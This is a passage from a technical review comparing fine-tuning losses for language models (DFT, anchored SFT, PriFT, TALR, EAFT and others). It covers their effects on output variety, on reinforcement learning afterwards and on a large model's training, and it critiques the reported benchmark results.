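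DFT's effect on variety also appears in the model's entropy, which is low when a few tokens hold nearly all the probability. *PriFT* reports that after DFT, entropy was close to zero at a large share of positions in 64 held-out maths answers. Accuracy after DFT was high with only a few attempts per problem, but it levelled off sooner than with other methods as the number of attempts rose to 64.

Low entropy is harmless when only one token is correct, as in the result of a sum, but it matters when several approaches are possible and the model now always uses the same one. Sampling a DFT model at a higher temperature might restore some variety, so a comparison at temperature 1.0 alone may overstate how much variety the model has lost. A higher temperature could not easily restore an approach whose first token now has a probability close to zero.

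### Starting reinforcement learning from a DFT model

Variety matters for reinforcement learning because GRPO learns only from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. With eight answers per question, 99% of groups are mixed if the model answers correctly half the time, but only 15% are mixed if it answers correctly 2% or 98% of the time.

*PriFT* applied 100 steps of DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to models first trained with SFT or DFT. The settings were the same for both, and the reward was +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with an extra penalty for overlong answers.

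| Model and first stage | Avg@16 before | Avg@16 after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, SFT | 17.84 | 32.22 | 50.28 | 61.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, DFT | 31.41 | 35.22 | 54.23 | 59.13 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, SFT | 23.22 | 42.67 | 55.03 | 70.24 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DFT | 36.36 | 39.63 | 57.41 | 59.40 |

The SFT models gained far more from reinforcement learning. This is partly expected, because reinforcement learning, like DFT, makes a model more reliable, and the DFT models already had much of that benefit. The final scores are a fairer comparison, and they are mixed. On the smaller model, DFT finished 3 points higher than SFT in Avg@16 and about 2.5 lower in Pass@16. On Qwen3-8B-Base, it finished 3 points lower in Avg@16 and almost 11 lower in Pass@16. Its final Pass@16 of 59.40 was still below the base model's 66.40 before any training.

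The results do not include reinforcement learning started directly from the base models, so they cannot show whether either first stage was worth running. Two models are also too few to tell whether size, the model family or chance reversed the order in Avg@16.

*GIFT* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a clearer disadvantage. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 10,000 maths solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then ran GRPO on 10,000 other problems. Performance was reportedly severely degraded when GRPO started from a DFT-trained model, compared with other starting points. The first stage made six passes over the data instead of the usual one, which gives the feedback loop more time to act. They also tested at temperature 0.6, where sharpening helps less.

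Drift alone does not fully explain this result either. Zhao and colleagues found the same degradation when they started from Zhu and colleagues' version of DFT, which has a KL penalty meant to prevent drift. Zhu's group had reported that this version was a better starting point than SFT on medical questions, but they did not test plain DFT in that role. The two groups used different models, data and lengths of training, any of which may explain the disagreement.

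A model's score before reinforcement learning can be a poor guide to its score afterwards, whichever loss was used in fine-tuning. *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a weighting scheme that may do no better than SFT at first but scores higher after GRPO. In a much larger study, *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2026) tested hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters on seven maths benchmarks and found that high scores after SFT did not reliably predict high scores after GRPO. Some models that SFT had improved ended up substantially worse after GRPO than models that had skipped SFT.

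Pass@k with a large k and the loss on reasoning examples held out of training both predicted the outcome better. For DFT, a k of 16 may not be large enough, because on both models in the table above, DFT had a higher Pass@16 than SFT before reinforcement learning but a lower one after it.

No one has yet run a comparable test of held-out loss on DFT models, but this loss should respond strongly to the changes described here. If the probability of a correct held-out token falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, its cross-entropy loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2, while the sum of probabilities that DFT maximises falls by only 0.0099. Someone planning to run reinforcement learning after DFT would therefore learn more from ordinary cross-entropy on held-out answers than from DFT's objective.

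## Corrected versions and use in large models

DFT barely trains unlikely tokens. It also reinforces the model's early preferences, because its weights come from the model being trained. Most later corrections address this reinforcement, but some of them train unlikely tokens even less.

### A penalty for leaving the base model

Nothing in the DFT loss limits how far the model can drift. Anchored SFT, the variant that Zhu and colleagues proposed, adds a term that does:

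$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchored}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DFT}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_s\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)\big)\big]$$

Here s is the prompt plus the example answer up to some position, and $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model. The main experiments set λ to 0.05, although in a separate sweep on medical questions, values near 0.1 worked best.

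The penalty covers the whole vocabulary at each position. It pushes each token's logit by λ times the difference between the token's base probability and its current one. At the first step the two models are identical, so the push is zero and the penalty does not speed up DFT's slow start.

In the earlier example with "The" and "It", DFT alone drives the probability of "The" from 0.6 towards 1. With the penalty, the probability stops at about 0.91 for λ = 0.05 or 0.85 for λ = 0.1, so the penalty limits sharpening but still allows a good deal of it.

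Zhu and colleagues also tried the KL divergence in the opposite direction, but it worked less well. This makes sense because DFT tends to sharpen a model's predictions. When probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.99 and 0.01, the divergence is 1.18 in the direction they chose and 0.46 in the other, so their choice penalizes the loss of plausible alternatives more strongly.

Their experiments include SFT with a KL penalty, which helps separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of the weighting. The medical scores below are for LLaMA-2-7B and the maths scores are for Qwen2.5-7B. The table again corrects printed maths averages that don't match the individual scores.

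| Training examples | SFT | SFT with penalty | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 10,000 | 33.37 | 30.95 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| Medical, 30,000 | 36.02 | 31.33 | 33.14 | 42.01 |
| Medical, 100,000 | 35.71 | 31.85 | 38.06 | 39.98 |
| Maths, 10,000 | 16.73 | 16.79 | 27.37 | 28.75 |
| Maths, 30,000 | 19.13 | 18.60 | 27.66 | 27.58 |
| Maths, 100,000 | 19.15 | 19.22 | 26.84 | 30.50 |

Plain DFT and anchored SFT are level on maths with 30,000 examples, the one case where the reported averages put DFT ahead. The paper prints 27.18 for anchored SFT, half a point below DFT, but the individual scores average 27.58.

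The medical result depends on combining the two changes. With 10,000 examples, the DFT weights alone lowered SFT's score by 4 points and the penalty alone lowered it by 2, but together they raised it by almost 9. On maths, the weights account for nearly all of the gain over SFT, and the penalty adds at most 3.7 points.

Anchored SFT more likely improved the medical score by teaching the model how to answer these questions, without disturbing what it already knew, than by adding medical knowledge. It scored 42% with 10,000 examples and 40% with 100,000, whereas a model learning facts from the explanations should have improved with ten times as many. The base model's 31% is also not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their method still relies on the base model's prior knowledge.

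The penalty requires a second model in memory. For LLaMA-2-7B on one A100 GPU, memory use rose from 39 to 88 GB and training time from 0.52 to 0.65 hours. The trained model can run alone because the penalty is part of the training loss only, although Zhu and colleagues write that inference also needs both models. With LoRA, one copy of the model can serve as both, because switching off the added matrices restores the base model. The LoRA version used 41 GB and scored 39.45 on the medical tests.

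They also tried replacing the KL penalty with α times the ordinary SFT loss, which needs no second model. This makes each token's weight p + α, so with α = 0.05 a token with probability 0.001 gets about 50 times its DFT weight. Medical scores ranged from 34 to 37 as α varied, well below the score with the KL penalty. The maths score fell from 27.5 to 16.8 as α rose from 0.01 to 10, at which point the loss is almost entirely SFT.

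On the medical questions, reinforcement learning reached a final score of 44.10 when it started from anchored SFT, compared with 42.25 from the base model and 40.24 from SFT. This advantage does not hold everywhere, since anchored SFT was a poor starting point in Zhao and colleagues' maths experiments.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) argue against any fixed anchor in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, because a pull towards the base model hinders further learning once a model has partly learned a new task. They first train an ordinary SFT model and freeze it. Then they start again from the base model and train it in rounds, each time towards a mixture of its current predictions and the frozen model's.

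On iGSM, a synthetic set of school maths problems, this raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 18.4% to 93.6%, while its average on general tests fell from 57.1 to 53.3. SFT with a low learning rate reached 93.0% on iGSM, but its general average fell further, to 49.6. The theory doesn't fully explain why this method preserves general abilities better. With the default settings, each round covers half the remaining distance to the SFT model, so if the fit were perfect, the base model would make up only 3% of the mixture after five rounds. The protection must therefore come from moving towards the SFT model gradually or from the imperfect fit.

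### Weights from the frozen base model

*PriFT* keeps DFT's weighting rule but changes which model supplies the probability. In the version called PriFT-prob, the frozen base model supplies it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PriFT-prob}} = -\sum_t p_t^{\text{base}} \log p_t$$

The weights never change, so they cannot reinforce themselves. In the example with "The" and "It", the model's probability for "The" settles at 0.69, which is the result of the first round of the loop described earlier.

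However, fixed weights make the slow start worse. In the single-token calculation, raising a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9 takes about 18,100 units of time, compared with 1,026 under DFT, because the weight stays at 0.001 as the probability rises.

*PriFT* acknowledges that raw probability can suppress important tokens in specialised subjects, and offers a second version, PriFT-mass. It adds up the base model's probabilities for every token that is no more likely than the target:

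$$u_t = \sum_{v:\;p_t^{\text{base}}(v)\,\le\,p_t^{\text{base}}(y_t)} p_t^{\text{base}}(v)$$

The target counts fully if $u_t$ is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the tokens that the base model prefers to the target hold more than half of the probability, and training skips it.

This can reverse the ranking by raw probability. If the base model gives the target 0.2, one other token 0.3, and ten more tokens 0.05 each, $u_t$ is 0.7 and the target counts towards the loss. If the target has 0.4 and a single rival has 0.6, $u_t$ is 0.4 and training skips the target. PriFT-mass therefore keeps unlikely tokens where the model is undecided, but not a runner-up to a token that has most of the probability. In the running example, it would discard every opening "It" and push "The" towards 1, as DFT does.

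Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained with PriFT-mass on 100,000 NuminaMath solutions, scored 40.67 in Avg@16 and 69.60 in Pass@16. This was 3.97 points above the strongest earlier method in Avg@16, TALR (described below), and 8.75 points above the strongest in Pass@16, anchored SFT.

The comparison between DFT and PriFT-prob is more informative, because only the source of the weights differs. Taking the weights from the base model raised Pass@16 from 53.86 to 68.62 and Avg@16 by 3.76 points. Nearly two thirds of the Pass@16 gain comes from the two smallest tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, on which PriFT-prob solved 16 more of the 70 problems than DFT. Still, Pass@16 rose on all five tests, and PriFT-prob's overall score exceeded the base model's 64.12, while neither SFT's nor DFT's did.

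The effect was smaller on Qwen3-8B-Base, where Pass@16 rose by 6.36 points and Avg@16 by only 0.29. Both versions of PriFT solved fewer problems within 16 attempts than the base model. PriFT's lead over SFT also depended on the training data. Its best version led by 17.1 points in Avg@16 and 14.1 in Pass@16 when trained on NuminaMath, but by 6.6 and 1.5 on ScaleQuest-Math, whose solutions suit the model better.

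For coding, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on about 35,000 Python examples. The model averaged 51.83 on four tests before training, 42.19 after DFT, 43.86 after SFT and 47.60 after anchored SFT. PriFT-prob raised the average to 55.25 and PriFT-mass raised it to 55.15. No other method improved on the starting model.

PriFT also did better than DFT as preparation for reinforcement learning. After the same DAPO training, Qwen3-8B-Base reached an Avg@16 of 47.65 when it started from PriFT-mass, 5 points higher than when it started from SFT and 8 points higher than from DFT. PriFT-prob and SFT both led to a Pass@16 of about 70.

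The extra computation is one forward pass over the data, which adds about a third to the computation for one epoch of training and about a sixth for two. The software can compute the weights in advance and store one number per token, so the base model needn't stay in memory. Doing the same for the full KL penalty in anchored SFT would take far more storage, because that penalty compares entire distributions.

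### Other weighting rules

Other groups still computed the weights from the current model but changed the weighting rule. In the table, H is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, and $\varphi = \log p + H$. The maths scores come from *PriFT*, which reran most of these methods in the same set-up. Each pair of scores is Avg@16 followed by Pass@16.

| Method | Weight on the token's loss | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base |
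|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 23.54, 55.52 | 23.22, 55.03 |
| DFT | $p$ | 35.89, 53.86 | 36.36, 57.41 |
| TALR | $p^{1/\tau}$, but at least 0.01 | 36.70, 58.06 | 35.07, 59.18 |
| ProFit | 1 if p exceeds a cut-off, otherwise 0 | not tested | not tested |
| EAFT | $H/\ln 20$ | 23.06, 56.75 | 23.58, 56.08 |
| IDFT | $p^{\exp(-\varphi)}$ | 35.46, 54.17 | 35.51, 49.50 |
| Anchored SFT | $p$, plus the KL penalty | 35.52, 60.85 | 35.01, 62.33 |
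| PriFT-prob | $p$ from the base model | 39.65, 68.62 | 36.65, 63.77 |
| PriFT-mass | 1 if $u_t \ge 0.5$, otherwise 0 | 40.67, 69.60 | 39.21, 65.58 |

Excluding PriFT, the methods that give unlikely tokens little weight score within about 1.7 points of each other in Avg@16. They differ more in Pass@16, where anchored SFT leads DFT by 5 to 7 points. On these models, anchored SFT's penalty improves the number of different problems solved rather than average accuracy.

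Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced **TALR** (token-adaptive loss reweighting) in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities* to stop training on a specialised subject from damaging a model's other abilities. They link the damage to large updates on unlikely tokens, and attribute the tokens' low probabilities to either missing knowledge or an unfamiliar style.

*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* describes a version in which τ is the median of the average losses of the sequences in the current batch, so the rule adapts to the data. When τ is 1, the weights are the same as DFT's, apart from the floor. When the model already predicts the answers well, τ is below 1 and TALR suppresses unlikely tokens more than DFT does. On data like the letter puzzles, where a typical target might have a probability of 0.01, τ would be about 4.6, and the token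 would keep 37% of its SFT weight, compared with 1% under DFT.

The floor of 0.01 also helps with DFT's slow start. By the same single-token calculation, DFT takes about 10,000 units of time to raise a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.9. Adding the floor would cut this to under 600, compared with 20 for SFT.

Lin and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate has much of the same effect. With plain SFT at a rate of 10⁻⁶, three small models averaged 53.4% on medical calculations, the new skill, and 69.2% on general tests of existing skills. TALR at the same rate scored 3.3 points lower on medical calculations (50.1%) and 2.5 points higher on the general tests (71.7%).

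**ProFit** drops every token below a fixed probability, like the variant that Li and colleagues tested on maths with a cut-off of 0.2. To justify dropping these tokens, ProFit's researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro to label tokens in reference answers as essential to the reasoning or replaceable. Most low-probability tokens were labelled replaceable. These labels are one model's judgement, and even if they are right, some essential tokens fall below the cut-off.

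*ProFit* compares the rule with SFT and DFT by training models on only 2,000 general-purpose examples and averaging their scores over five tests of science, maths and instruction-following.

| Model | SFT | DFT | ProFit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 28.51 | 30.20 | 31.49 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.39 | 50.30 | 52.33 |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 51.20 | 56.38 | 58.72 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28.03 | 27.10 | 28.54 |
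| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.70 | 22.38 | 27.04 |

ProFit beat DFT on every model, by 1.3 to 4.7 points. On the two models outside the Qwen family, where DFT trailed SFT, ProFit beat SFT by at most about half a point.

**EAFT** (entropy-adaptive fine-tuning) weights each token's loss by the model's uncertainty, measured as entropy, instead of by the target's probability. To save memory, it calculates entropy over only the 20 most likely tokens and divides by ln 20, the maximum for 20 outcomes. The weight is near 1 when probability is spread across many tokens and near 0 when almost all of it is on one.

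**IDFT** combines probability and entropy through a quantity φ, which compares the target's log-probability with the average log-probability of tokens sampled from the model. If the target is about as likely as a typical sample, φ is near 0 and the weight is close to DFT's. If the target is much less likely, the exponent grows quickly and the weight drops to nearly 0.

### The disagreement over uncertain tokens

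The arithmetic example, where the target is "14", shows how much these rules differ. In the first case, the model gives "20" a probability of 0.95 and "14" a probability of 0.05. In the second, it gives each of 20 numbers, including "14", a probability of 0.05. In the third, it gives "14" a probability of 0.95 and "20" a probability of 0.05.

| Method | Confidently wrong | Uncertain | Confidently right |
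|---|---|---|---|
| DFT | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| TALR, with τ = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| ProFit, with a cut-off of 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| EAFT | 0.07 | 1 | 0.07 |
| IDFT | almost 0 | 0.05 | 0.96 |
| PriFT-mass | 0 | 1 | 1 |

DFT, TALR and ProFit treat the first two cases alike because their weights depend only on p. EAFT and PriFT-mass give full weight to the uncertain case, on the reasoning that a model with no strong prediction can learn from the token without having to unlearn much. IDFT also distinguishes the two cases, but gives the uncertain one no more weight than DFT does.

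*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (EAFT) argues that probability-based rules risk amplifying harmful updates when the model is confidently wrong, but this is not true of DFT. When a target's probability p is below 0.05, its own contribution to the entropy, −p log p, is more than p ln 20, so EAFT gives it a larger weight than DFT does. EAFT is distinctive because it trains fully on uncertain tokens and almost ignores tokens that the model already predicts with confidence.

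EAFT also preserves the balance between alternatives because it gives every possible target at a position the same weight. In the example with "The" and "It", the model still settles at 0.6 and 0.4, as under SFT. DFT's gains at temperature 1.0 seem to come largely from sharpening, which EAFT does not cause. This would explain why EAFT scored about the same as SFT in the table of maths results, and 12 to 13 points below DFT in Avg@16.

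The methods ranked in the opposite order in the EAFT researchers' own tests. The researchers trained on 19,000 correct answers written by Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, and measured maths accuracy, general knowledge and instruction-following.

| Model | Maths: SFT | Maths: DFT | Maths: EAFT | General: before | General: SFT | General: DFT | General: EAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 69.4 | 63.5 | 69.3 | 81.1 | 76.5 | 78.1 | 80.1 |
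| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 66.5 | 55.3 | 65.5 | 84.8 | 81.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 40.1 | 36.4 | 39.4 | 76.6 | 70.6 | 68.2 | 72.7 |

DFT scored 3.7 to 11.2 points lower than SFT in maths on all three models. Two of the three maths tests have only 30 problems each, but a gap of 11 points is about ten problems. The reversal is most likely due to the data. Answers from a strong model, filtered for correctness, contain more worth learning than NuminaMath's uneven solutions, and DFT gives little weight to much of it.

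EAFT's maths accuracy is within about a point of SFT's on all five models across both sets of tests, whether SFT did well or badly. EAFT is best understood as a way for a model to learn what SFT would have taught it while keeping its general abilities. The paper also describes it this way, and warns against using it to correct outdated facts, where the aim is to change something the model confidently believes.

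*PriFT* tests more directly which tokens matter, by training LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical examples with only half of the tokens in each run. Either the model being trained or the frozen base model selected those tokens.

| Tokens used | Chosen by the model in training | Chosen by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| More likely half | 27.32 | 30.59 |
| Less likely half | 33.78 | 35.68 |
| Half with higher entropy | 31.04 | 33.91 |
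| Half with lower entropy | 24.27 | 27.37 |

SFT on all tokens scored 33.37. Training on tokens that were hard or uncertain for the model helped more than training on easy ones, which supports the reasoning behind EAFT and is the reverse of what Li and colleagues found on maths. But weighting every token by its base probability, which favours likely tokens, scored 35.81, no different from training on the less likely half alone. The experiment therefore doesn't favour either rule, since two nearly opposite choices gave the same result. It more clearly supports using the base model to make the choice, since that scored better in every row.

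### Palmyra x6

Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, used a form of anchored SFT for Palmyra x6, which has 744 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active for each token. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (Du, Kamble and colleagues, 2026) describes fine-tuning GLM-5.2, an open model, to use software tools over many steps. The team used DFT's token weights and added a KL term with a coefficient of 0.1. Most of the models in the research comparisons are at most a hundredth the size of Palmyra x6.

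The report doesn't show whether the DFT weighting helped. The team made twelve development runs, some with plain SFT, but published no scores for them. The final run also used a different base model and optimizer from those runs. Palmyra x6 beat Writer's previous default model on all six benchmarks in the company's own evaluation, by up to 32 points, but there are no scores for GLM-5.2 on the same tasks. The gains could therefore come from the new base model, the training data or the loss.

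Writer's KL term also differs from the one Zhu and colleagues used. It looks only at the target token, through the ratio r of the token's base probability to its current one:

$$K\,(r - 1 - \log r), \qquad r = \frac{p^{\text{base}}}{p}, \qquad K = 0.1$$

This saves computation, but it penalises increases in the target token's probability, which training is meant to raise. Differentiating the combined loss shows that p rises only while p is greater than K(1 − r). For a target with a base probability below 0.025, that condition fails before p reaches 0.05. A token that starts at 0.01 would stall at about 0.011, whereas under the full penalty at the same strength it could rise to about 0.90. Updates on related tokens might still raise such a token's probability, but without them, this loss cannot be used to teach the model a target that had a very low probability under the base model.

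That may matter little for Palmyra x6 because of how Writer made its training data. A model attempted each task with an outline of a successful solution in its prompt, an approach adapted from Shenfeld and colleagues, and Writer kept only the attempts that passed automatic checks. The resulting text should contain few tokens to which that model assigns low probability. However, Writer kept the data when it changed the base model, so GLM-5.2 may not have generated the text.

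The training was also very gentle, with one pass over a small set of examples at a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Du and colleagues don't give the size of the final set, but a stricter filter kept 240 examples, or 37%. If they applied that filter to the final set, the whole run took about 40 steps.

They did compare Palmyra x6 with GLM-5.2 on safety. On FORTRESS, a set of 500 adversarial prompts, Palmyra x6 scored 55.4 without its system message and GLM-5.2 scored 58.4. With the message, Palmyra x6 scored 67.0. On truthfulness, Palmyra x6 scored 80.6% and GLM-5.2 scored 81.5%. Du and colleagues had expected the KL term to limit changes in refusal behaviour. These small differences are consistent with that, but the low learning rate could equally explain them. It was half the rate at which Lin and colleagues found that plain SFT preserved most general abilities.
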